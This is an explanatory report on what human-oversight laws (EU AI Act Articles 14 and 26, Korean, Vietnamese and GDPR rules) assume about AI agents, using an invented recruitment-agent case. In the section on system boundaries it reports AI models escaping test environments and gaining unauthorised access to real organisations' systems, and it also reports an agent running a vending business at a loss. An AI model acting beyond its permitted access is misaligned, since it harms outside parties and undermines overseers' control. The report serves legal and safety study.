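# What legal human oversight requirements assume about AI systems

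## What human oversight laws require and how to find what they assume

In AI law, human oversight is a requirement that people be able to monitor, correct and stop an AI system. The best-known version is Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024. South Korea and Vietnam have enacted their own oversight duties, and the EU's data protection law has given people a related right since 2018.

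A duty of this kind protects people only if the system and the setting where it runs meet certain conditions. The system has to produce output that a person can see and understand, slowly enough for the person to review it. A stop command has to stop the system without making matters worse, and an identifiable company has to answer for each decision. Most of these conditions hold without special effort for software that scores a loan application and gives the score to a bank clerk. They may not hold for AI agents, because agents carry out long tasks by themselves and often combine models from several companies.

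### Agents, and the people responsible for them

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps by using tools, with limited human involvement. The tools are other programs, and each request the agent makes to one, such as to send an email or change a record, is a tool call. This limited human involvement is in tension with a law that requires people to oversee the system.

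*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run one in its office. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. A later version, at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The sums were trivial, but the paper focuses on the fact that no single wrong output explains the losses, which came from a series of small actions across the whole operation.

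The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most of them count as "AI systems". The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* reproduces, covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to generate outputs, including decisions. That is broad enough to include nearly any agent. But the oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, meaning those in categories, such as recruitment or credit scoring, that are subject to the Act's strictest requirements. A system's category usually depends on its intended purpose, the use for which the provider says it is meant. Article 14 therefore applies to an agent sold for sorting job applicants but not to much the same software sold for booking travel, however capable it is.

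The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person using the system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. When an employer buys screening software, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The overseer is the natural person (a human being, not a company) whom the deployer assigns to watch the system in use and to intervene. This report uses "overseer" because the Act has no short name for this person.

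### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* carries the official text, consolidated as at 27 July 2026. It has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 sets the general standard. Providers must design and develop high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. (Paragraph 1 does not specify who has this duty, but Article 16 assigns it to providers.) Because the standard covers oversight during use, testing before release is not enough, however thorough. The paragraph does not define how to measure whether oversight is effective.

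Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used for its intended purpose or under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The legislators singled out risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", so the overseer is there to catch what good data, accuracy testing and risk management have missed. The definition of foreseeable misuse includes use that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Problems between two agents can therefore fall within the aim of oversight if the provider could have foreseen them.

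Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a vendor of recruitment software might add a pause button, or write in the manual that the employer's staff must check rejections. Either way, the provider decides what oversight will consist of before the system reaches its first customer. Tying oversight to autonomy is awkward for agents, because the more a system does by itself, the more oversight paragraph 3 requires and the harder that oversight is to carry out.

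Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on what a machine tells them;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools exist;
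- (d) decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A safe state is the condition in which a halted system causes no further harm. The Act requires a safe state but does not define the term. Paragraph 4 lists only things the overseer must be able to do. It does not oblige the overseer to read any particular output or to press the stop button when something goes wrong.

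Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd from a camera. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to check each result before anybody acts on it. The legislators could have written a similar rule for recruitment or credit but did not.

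AESIA, Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, takes a similar view of the rest of the article. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of human involvement: people may be able to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, monitor its operation and step in during its life cycle, or only watch its overall activity and decide when to use it. The guide describes intervention in every cycle as "not possible or desirable" in many cases, but it adds that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the other checks on it must be. There is disagreement about how flexibly the duty can be read before it stops serving its purpose.

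### What the deployer must do

The provider builds the controls, and the deployer supplies the person who uses them. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Under Article 26(2), deployers must choose overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to act, and must give them "the necessary support". The article sets no figures for hours, caseload or the number of systems one person may watch. The requirement to provide "support" is the closest it comes, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight.

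Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products) without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The duty to suspend use is stronger than Article 14(4)(e), which requires only that somebody be able to stop the system. Its weakness is that it applies only when the deployer sees grounds for suspicion, which depends heavily on the provider's instructions and tools.

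Two other paragraphs of Article 26 are relevant to agents. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places any duty on the overseer personally.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, these two articles do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product laws such as those on medical devices. Recruitment falls in the earlier group, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment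 among the Annex III uses whose deadline moved. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

According to the recitals to the amending law, the delay was due to late technical standards and late national arrangements for governance and for assessing whether systems conform. One of the missing standards, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and AESIA listed it in December 2025 as still under development. Companies were about to be required to provide effective oversight without an agreed technical account of how to do so.

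The amending law also exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor that launches a recruitment agent in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change its design could sell it to private employers for years without any duty under Article 14.

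### Oversight duties in other laws

South Korea's AI Framework Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. In the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), "high-impact AI" includes AI used for evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights, such as employment and loan assessments. Businesses that offer such AI need a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The statute gives little further detail about this requirement.

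The science ministry filled in the detail, first in drafts released for comment in September 2025. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the drafts required operators to define when and how people can intervene, install interruption and rollback mechanisms, train staff, and name a responsible manager with contact details. The requirement to name a manager goes further than Article 14, which does not require an organisation to identify anyone to the public. The drafts also let a business that uses another company's AI count the developer's measures as its own, as long as it does not substantially change what the system does. A company could therefore satisfy part of its oversight duty without having looked at the system in its own setting.

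Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, has the widest wording of the group. Article 4(2), as translated in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on the government's news site, sets a general principle that people must keep a capacity for "human intervention over all decisions and actions" of AI systems. The principle is not limited to high-risk systems. It also covers actions, while the EU text refers to outputs, so read literally it applies to every tool call an agent makes. AESIA's guide treats that degree of control as often undesirable.

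The duties for high-risk systems are more specific. Providers must design these systems for human oversight and intervention, and deployers must keep the ability to intervene during use. Article 7(4) forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or falsify oversight mechanisms. Article 14 of the EU Act contains no such prohibition. Most existing systems have a grace period until 1 March 2027, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026). The firm also warns that much of the law is vague and awaits clarification from the government.

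Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, instead gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give the example of online recruitment without any human intervention. Companies may still make such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, where a law authorises them, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 doesn't require anyone to watch the system while it runs. A human is involved either early enough that the decision is not solely automated, or afterwards, when the person affected complains. The legislative package that produced the AI Omnibus also contains proposals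 to amend the GDPR, but White & Case reported after July 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that American state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. In a wider survey of forty instruments from several countries, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system.

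### How to find the assumptions

An assumption here is a fact about the system or its setting that must hold for an oversight duty to achieve its purpose. Under Article 14(2), that purpose is to make harms to health, safety and fundamental rights fewer and smaller. A duty therefore works when someone's ability to watch and intervene reduces those harms. A company can comply by having the required button, manual and trained employee, and still prevent no harm.

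We can find what an oversight law assumes by asking, for each clause, what must be true for the duty to work, who is legally required to make it true, and what follows if it is false. It is mostly the second question that separates what the law requires from what it assumes. Some of the necessary facts are properties that the law requires the provider to build, such as a stop procedure or a monitoring interface. The law takes the others for granted and doesn't require anyone to make them true.

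Facts of this kind tend to be assumed in a provision's nouns. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build a procedure, but it mentions "a safe state" as though every system already had one. A lift is in a safe state when it is stationary and its doors can open. A half-finished batch of bank transfers may have no safe state, and no provision requires anyone to create one. Article 14(4)(d) likewise mentions "the output", in the singular. Gardhouse and colleagues find similar premises in the AI Act as a whole. They write that the Act "(tacitly) assumes" that one can draw a meaningful boundary around a system at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides cleanly between separate roles. They think these premises are workable for many conventional systems but brittle for agents.

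Every oversight rule depends on more facts than anyone could list, including that the electricity stays on and that the overseer can read. The ones worth examining are those that were safe to assume for scoring software but might be false for agents.

One objection to looking for assumptions in Article 14(4) is that it is a command and therefore assumes nothing. Legislators required high-risk systems to have a stop function without predicting that they would have one, and a provider that cannot build one may not lawfully sell the system. If some agents turn out to be impossible to stop, then on this view the clause works as intended by keeping them off the market.

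This objection is largely right for properties that a provider controls and an assessor can check before sale. But a command still assumes that someone can carry it out. The legislators evidently saw this problem, because they wrote "when technically feasible" into paragraph 3 and "as appropriate and proportionate" into paragraph 4. Those qualifications weaken the idea that the law bars every system that falls short, because a provider can argue that a particular control was not feasible or not proportionate and sell the system without it.

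The objection also conflates having a stop function with stopping. Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice, which takes more than a technical artifact such as a switch. Somebody also needs the authority to use the switch and evidence that justifies using it, and it has to be settled whose knowledge counts. His plainest example is an accident on 27 February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, though any of them could have pressed the stop button beside them, which was marked as the law requires. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. The law required a stop button and assumed that somebody would press it.

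The distinction affects enforcement. If a provider fails to build something the law requires, a known company is in breach. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones and the "small mid-caps" just above them. If a fact the law assumed turns out to be false, harm may occur even though everyone complied, and the regulator then has nobody to pursue.

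Applied to the main clauses, the questions give the following:

| Clause | What must be true | Who must make it true | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a): monitor | A person can notice an anomaly while there is still time to act | Provider, for the monitoring tools; nobody expressly, for the pace of the work | The overseer finds the fault after the harm |
| 14(4)(c): interpret | What the overseer sees is a sound basis for judging what the system did | Provider | The overseer approves or rejects by guesswork |
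| 14(4)(d): override or reverse | There is an identifiable output, and people can undo its effects | Provider, for the control; nobody expressly, for effects outside the system | The record changes but the harm remains |
| 14(4)(e): stop | The whole system halts on command, and a harmless halted condition exists | Provider, for the procedure; nobody expressly, for the existence of that condition | The work carries on elsewhere, or the halt does damage of its own |
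| 26(2): assign an overseer | The deployer has enough control of the system to pass some on to a person | Deployer, for its own staff only | The overseer has a title and little power |
| 26(5): monitor and suspend | The deployer can see enough to suspect a risk | Deployer, relying on the provider's instructions | Nobody suspends the system |

### An invented example: the recruitment agent

These conditions are easier to test against a specific case. The following case is invented, but agents now on sale could do everything it describes.

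An employer advertises several jobs and receives 1,200 applications. To process them, it uses a recruitment agent that a software vendor sells under its own name for this purpose. The agent processes all the applications in a single 10-hour run, making 10 tool calls for each one, or 12,000 in all. It fetches the application, has the CV read, looks up the job requirements, enters a score in the employer's records and so on. With the tenth call, it emails the applicant an invitation to interview or a rejection. On average, it finishes an application every 30 seconds and makes a tool call every three seconds.

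The vendor made neither of the system's two AI models. One company's model directs the work, deciding which tool to call next, and writes the emails. Another company's model reads the CVs and reports what is in them. This is a multi-model deployment, a system in which several models each do part of the work. The employer has assigned one overseer from its personnel department, who has 30 hours for the task that week.

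Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The two model companies may have separate duties as suppliers of general-purpose models, but neither sells a recruitment system. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so if the vendor puts the agent on the market after 2 December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 apply in full. The Act exempts some minor Annex III systems, but not those that profile people, which an agent does when it scores applicants.

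The agent's status varies elsewhere. In South Korea it would very probably count as high-impact AI today. In Vietnam its status would depend on the prime minister's list of high-risk systems, but the general principle about intervention in "all decisions and actions" would apply either way. A rejection email sent without anyone looking at it would probably count as a decision based solely on automated processing under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the applicant could then ask a human to reconsider it.

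## The assumption of a fixed system with one output to review

Article 14 suits software that takes in a file, returns a result and waits, such as a program that scores loan applications for a bank clerk. The software stays the same from day to day, and the clerk has one number to judge. The recruitment agent instead chooses its next step as it works, and it has already taken most of the steps that matter to the applicant by the time it produces anything like a result.

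### What Article 14 treats as fixed

Points (a) and (e) of Article 14(4) concern the system's operation, and points (c) and (d) concern its output. None of them mentions intermediate results, such as a CV summary that a later step relies on.

An intermediate result can fairly be read as an output, since the Act's definition of an AI system refers to "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and a CV summary is content. Points (c) and (d) would then apply to every step. But the recruitment agent would have at least 12,000 outputs in ten hours, and the article doesn't indicate which of them the overseer should look at. Since the duty covers only what is "appropriate and proportionate", the vendor could argue that showing the overseer the last output for each applicant is enough.

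Paragraph 3 requires the provider to settle the oversight measures before it markets the system, so by then the provider needs a fairly good idea of what the system will do. This is harder to predict for an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, points out that an agent evaluates the results of its actions and adjusts its plan. The invented example gives every application the same ten tool calls to keep the arithmetic simple. A real agent might need seven for a tidy CV and twenty for a scanned one, and might use a tool on the scanned CV that it didn't use on the tidy one.

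Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, have a compact way of writing down what "the system" consists of:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The recruitment vendor builds the harness and picks the models. The employer supplies the environment (its records, its mailbox, its job descriptions) and the instructions. So the vendor has to settle the oversight measures when it knows only two of the four things that will determine the agent's behaviour. This is partly true of scoring software too, but its environment only supplies the input, whereas an agent's environment responds to each step and so influences the next one.

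Nannini and colleagues think a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is good advice for a recruitment agent with a closed list of tools, but it is much harder to follow for an agent that can browse the web or write and run its own code, because no list of its possible actions exists. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

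### Intended purpose and open-ended agents

The Act does fix what a system is, through the intended purpose that the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The recruitment agent's purpose is easy to identify because the vendor sells it for sorting job applicants. But many agents are sold as assistants for any office task, and an employer could give one of those the same 1,200 applications.

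Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service will not help a provider whose demonstrations or product positioning promote that use. Any limits must be concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

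This closes a loophole, but it leaves the seller of a general office agent with an awkward choice. The seller can exclude recruitment clearly and everywhere, which keeps the agent outside Article 14 for that use. (A customer who uses it for hiring anyway may take on the provider's duties, a complication covered in the later section on responsibility.) Or the seller can leave recruitment in, along with credit, exam marking and benefit claims, and identify suitable oversight measures for all of them before the first sale. One stop button might work for every use, but the interpretation tools would have to differ, because an overseer judging a refused loan needs to see different things from one judging an exam mark.

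One can again defend this as the law keeping unsuitable systems off the market. The defence is stronger here than for the stop button, because the provider fully controls marketing. But it only addresses the agent's purpose. Even though the recruitment agent has a clear purpose, the overseer still has to find where in the chain the agent makes a decision.

### Which step is the decision?

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to determine where in a chain of steps a decision was made. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

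A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only passed information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions. On that view, Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to the lender but not to SCHUFA.

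The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the processing was automated. The CJEU held that the score affected people significantly, because the German court had found that lenders drew "strongly" on it and that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It therefore treated producing the score as a decision in itself.

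The Court also reasoned that if the score were merely preparatory, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would have made no decision, or from the lender, because it generally would not have had the information. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, notes that it was less clear that a score is a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The Court might have reached a different answer if lenders had often departed from the score.

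The same reasoning applies to the recruitment agent. Suppose the employer makes the agent pause before its tenth call so that the overseer can check each recommendation before an email goes out, and the overseer overturns 12 of the 1,200. The score has then determined the outcome in 99% of cases. By the CJEU's logic, the agent probably took the decision when it scored the applicant, several steps before the overseer saw anything, even though the overseer approved every email. The Court asked how far the score determined what happened to OQ, not whether the score was accurate, so its reasoning would apply even if the overseer agreed so often because the scores were good.

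It is less clear how far back this goes. If the CV summary also counted as a decision because the score draws strongly on it, nearly every step would contain a decision and the word would stop being useful. A plausible line is between evaluating a person and recording a fact about them, since the case concerned profiling, which means evaluation. A summary that gives an applicant's experience as eleven months records a fact, even if the figure is wrong. The summary is harder to classify if the model that reads the CVs writes "limited experience" instead.

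The analogy is limited because the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR, and its judgment does not determine what Article 14 of the AI Act requires. The Court was also concerned that the borrower would lack protection because the process was split between the agency and the lender. A job applicant at least knows to ask the employer, but the employer may be no more able to answer than OQ's lender was, since the vendor and the two model companies know more about how the score was produced.

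If the overseer's job is to prevent harm, it makes sense to place them at or before the step that determines the outcome. Article 14 does not expressly require this, so a vendor could show the overseer only the final recommendation and still argue that it had supplied everything listed in paragraph 4.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Like the CJEU, the Commission gives more weight in its draft to a step's influence on the outcome than to its formal place in the process. According to the Commission, whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on its intended purpose, which a human in the process cannot change. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a provider can't use it as an argument that its system is not high-risk.

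Human involvement can matter in one limited way, because the division of labour between person and machine can help to show that a system's task is minor. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment that a person will make. A general input, such as a list of the relevant legal provisions, may count as preparation. A specific recommendation on the case does not, because the Commission considers that it plays a "decisive role" in the assessment.

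The recruitment examples in the draft show how little weight the Commission gives to a reviewer at the end. One tool ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it. The draft still classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. Another tool runs background checks and labels applicants by risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but an employer may drop the "high risk" applicants before a caseworker opens their files. Someone who reviews only the remaining files won't see the tool's mistakes about the applicants who were dropped.

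The draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The Commission says it wants to stop providers from escaping the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The draft applies the same principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided the actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component that would qualify for an exemption on its own loses that exemption when it is part of a combined system.

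In the example, a model that only converted CVs to a standard format and sorted degrees into categories might be exempt if it were sold separately. It is not exempt as part of the recruitment agent, because its output contributes to the score. Only "genuinely separable" functions can be exempt. A program that books interview rooms after the invitations have gone out would probably qualify.

The Commission sensibly treats the whole chain as the high-risk system, but it has not yet explained what the overseer of a chain must be able to see. The draft covers only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements. Until those appear, vendors have to work out for themselves whether a chain classified as one system may also be presented to the overseer as having one output.

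The draft may still change. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

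### How errors pass through ten steps

The cost of looking only at the end can be estimated with some simple arithmetic. Suppose each of the agent's ten steps goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go right is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one error is the remainder:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

An agent that is 99% reliable at every step would make an error in about 115 of 1,200 applications, or nearly one in ten. About 110 of those would contain exactly one error, and about five would contain more.

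The 1% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1% per step, about 12 applications would contain an error. A longer chain would increase the number of applications with errors, to about 312 with 30 steps at 1% each.

Assuming that errors are independent is also a simplification, but it affects the average less than one might expect. The number of affected applications would range from 12 (1%) if errors always fell on the same applications to 120 (10%) if they never coincided, and the figure for independent errors is near the top of that range. The assumption does hide the risk of many errors on the same day. If the agent misreads the requirements for one job and reuses its mistake, every application for that job is wrong at once, while on other days nothing goes wrong.

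Some of these errors will be harmless, such as a typing mistake in an internal note. The agent may notice and correct others, and a few will be obvious, like a score of 410 out of 100. The worrying errors look normal. For example, the reading model might report a nurse's eleven years of experience as eleven months. The agent would then give her a low score and recommend rejecting her for lack of experience. That recommendation would be sensible if she had eleven months' experience, and only her CV would contradict it, because everything else on the overseer's screen would fit. The overseer could open the CV, but the employer bought the agent to avoid having someone read 1,200 CVs. The next section discusses whether 30 hours would be enough to read them.

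### Approving a plan, an action or a result

An employer could ask its overseer to approve the agent's plan before the run starts, to approve each action before the agent takes it, or to review the final recommendation for each applicant. In the example, the agent sends the emails itself, so applicants would receive the result before a person could review it. For the last option to work, the agent would therefore have to stop after nine steps and wait for the review.

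With that pause in place, about 104 applications would already contain an error when the overseer saw the recommendation. In about 11 more, the only error would come in the tenth step, after the overseer had approved. The three kinds of approval catch different mistakes:

| Error | Approving the plan | Approving each action | Reviewing the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule penalises career breaks | Catches it if the plan states the rule | Unlikely, since each call follows the rule | Only as a pattern across many applicants |
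| The reading model turns eleven years into eleven months | Too early | Only if the overseer opens the CV | Only if the overseer opens the CV |
| The agent enters a score on the wrong applicant's record | Too early | Catches it if the request shows whose score it is | Perhaps, if the score looks odd |
| The agent searches an applicant's social media, which was not in the plan | Too early | Catches it before the search | No sign, unless the recommendation mentions it |
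| The agent emails the wrong person | Too early | Catches it before the email goes out | Too early |

Approving the plan takes by far the least effort, because one approval covers all 1,200 applications. It is also the best chance to catch a bad rule, which does more damage than any single error. But agents revise their plans as they work, so the agent may not follow the plan the overseer approved.

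Approving every action would mean 12,000 approvals. Software can take over some of that work. Zhu and Cai explain that when an agent sends a structured request to another program, that program can check the sender's identity, test whether the request is valid and keep a record. This is easier than checking an agent that clicks through web pages. But checking one action at a time misses harm that builds up gradually. The office vending machine lost its money gradually, and someone approving each sale might well have let most of them through.

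Reviewing the recommendation lets the overseer see what is about to happen to a real person, and it is closest to what Article 14(4)(d) describes. But it is a rather weak way to find errors unless the overseer compares the recommendation with something the agent did not write. Zhu and Cai argue that verification in general should compare the actual state of affairs with the objective, rather than ask the same model whether it thinks it succeeded. Reviewing a recommendation with a tidy list of reasons is close to asking the model. The misread CV is probably the most ordinary error in the table, and none of the three approvals catches it unless somebody opens the original document.

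### When the system's boundary is in the wrong place

Each of these checks also relies on someone knowing which of the agent's actions affect the outside world. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had been wrong about this in several of its own tests.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests involving a third party's test environment, and had then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It explained in a later assessment that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that released versions have. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence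 that their surroundings were real.

In Anthropic's own incidents, the operators wrongly believed that a boundary was in place. Two similar-sounding disclosures from that summer involved different failures. On 21 July OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, so a boundary existed but failed. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic pointed out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

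In a closed simulation, a tester can reasonably judge a run by whether the model completed the task, because each intermediate action is only a step towards that result. If the same simulation is connected to the internet, each step may harm somebody, whatever the final result. The network setting that creates this risk would not appear in the model's output.

These tests measured hacking ability with safeguards removed, so they are poor evidence of how often a recruitment agent would cause damage. They are better evidence that the people in charge can misjudge where a system ends, since Anthropic, a specialist company, did so. A recruitment vendor could make the same mistake by running a trial on old applications while the agent is still connected to the employer's live mailbox. The trial report would show 1,200 recommendations but not the emails the agent had sent, and the first sign of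 trouble would be replies from confused applicants.

Anthropic found the three incidents by searching the transcripts of its tests, but an AI agent it used to search 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth, which the company disclosed on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. Anthropic has also engaged METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. An employer that plans to check its agent's intermediate steps from the logs afterwards would rely on the same kind of search.

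## The assumption that a person has time to review

No checkpoint in the recruitment example catches the misread CV unless the overseer opens the original document. At two minutes per application, checking all 1,200 applications that the agent processes in ten hours could take 40 hours. Catching such errors therefore depends on how much time the employer gives the overseer and how well a person can concentrate during hours of repetitive checking.

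### Where Article 14 takes time for granted

Several phrases in Article 14(4) make sense only if the overseer has time. Under point (a), the overseer must be able to "duly monitor" the system's operation. Someone who glances at a screen once an hour is monitoring the system, but hardly "duly", and the article sets no standard for what counts as "duly".

Point (d) refers to a decision "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override its output. To make that decision about one applicant, the overseer has to notice something unusual about the case before the agent sends the email.

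Point (b) concerns the overseer's ability to remain aware of automation bias. An overseer who is aware of the bias at the start of a shift may have forgotten it 400 recommendations later. The point also requires only awareness, so an overseer could meet it and still approve every recommendation.

The provider has to make these things possible, but the employer decides how many hours of oversight to pay for, guided only by the duty to give "necessary support". A provider can therefore supply a good monitoring screen that nobody has time to look at. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) find the same gap in governance frameworks generally, which list what overseers must be able to do but contain little on whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision point.

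The unfinished technical standard on human oversight might help. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 must address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps by itself. But the draft was still confidential in early 2026, so employers could not plan their staffing around it.

### Calculating the review load

The review load compares the time that checking would take with the time the overseer has:

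review load = (number of items × minutes per item) ÷ minutes available

At a load of 1, checking takes all of the overseer's time. Above 1, the overseer has to skip items, hurry, or delay the agent. The overseer in the example has 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes. Spending two minutes on each of the 1,200 applications takes 2,400 minutes, so the load is 2,400 ÷ 1,800, or about 1.3.

| Way of reviewing | Items | Time per item | Time needed | Time available | Load |
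|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching every tool call live | 12,000 | 10 seconds | 33 hours | 10 hours | 3.3 |
| Pausing the agent to approve every tool call | 12,000 | 10 seconds | 33 hours | 30 hours | 1.1 |
| Checking every application | 1,200 | 2 minutes | 40 hours | 30 hours | 1.3 |

The agent makes a tool call every 3 seconds during the ten-hour run, so an overseer who keeps pace has time to read about a dozen words per call. If the overseer spreads the review over all 30 hours, they have 9 seconds per call, or 90 seconds per application.

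The figure for pausing the agent is too low. The agent still needs ten hours of working time, split into three-second gaps between approvals. The overseer can't do anything useful in three seconds, so the job takes about 43 hours, and the load is 1.4.

An employer could handle any of these loads. One that attracts 1,200 applicants can probably afford a second overseer, and two people with 30 hours each could check every application with time to spare. But the time spent on oversight reduces the saving that justified buying the agent. If a recruiter without the agent needs five minutes per application, all 1,200 take 100 hours. Two-minute checks would use up 40 of the 100 hours that the agent was supposed to save. Articles 14 and 26 don't specify how much of that saving the employer should give up.

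A faster agent makes this worse only for live review. If the run took five hours instead of ten, the overseer would have 1.5 seconds per call while watching, but checking the applications afterwards would still take 40 hours. The time needed for that later check depends on the number of applications, and an employer with a cheap agent has less reason to limit it.

### What people do when approvals pile up

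Doubts about human reviewers predate AI agents. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people were generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expected. Green also warned that such policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a flawed tool and point to the human who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Much of this earlier debate was about tools such as risk scores, which give a reviewer far less to look at than an agent does.

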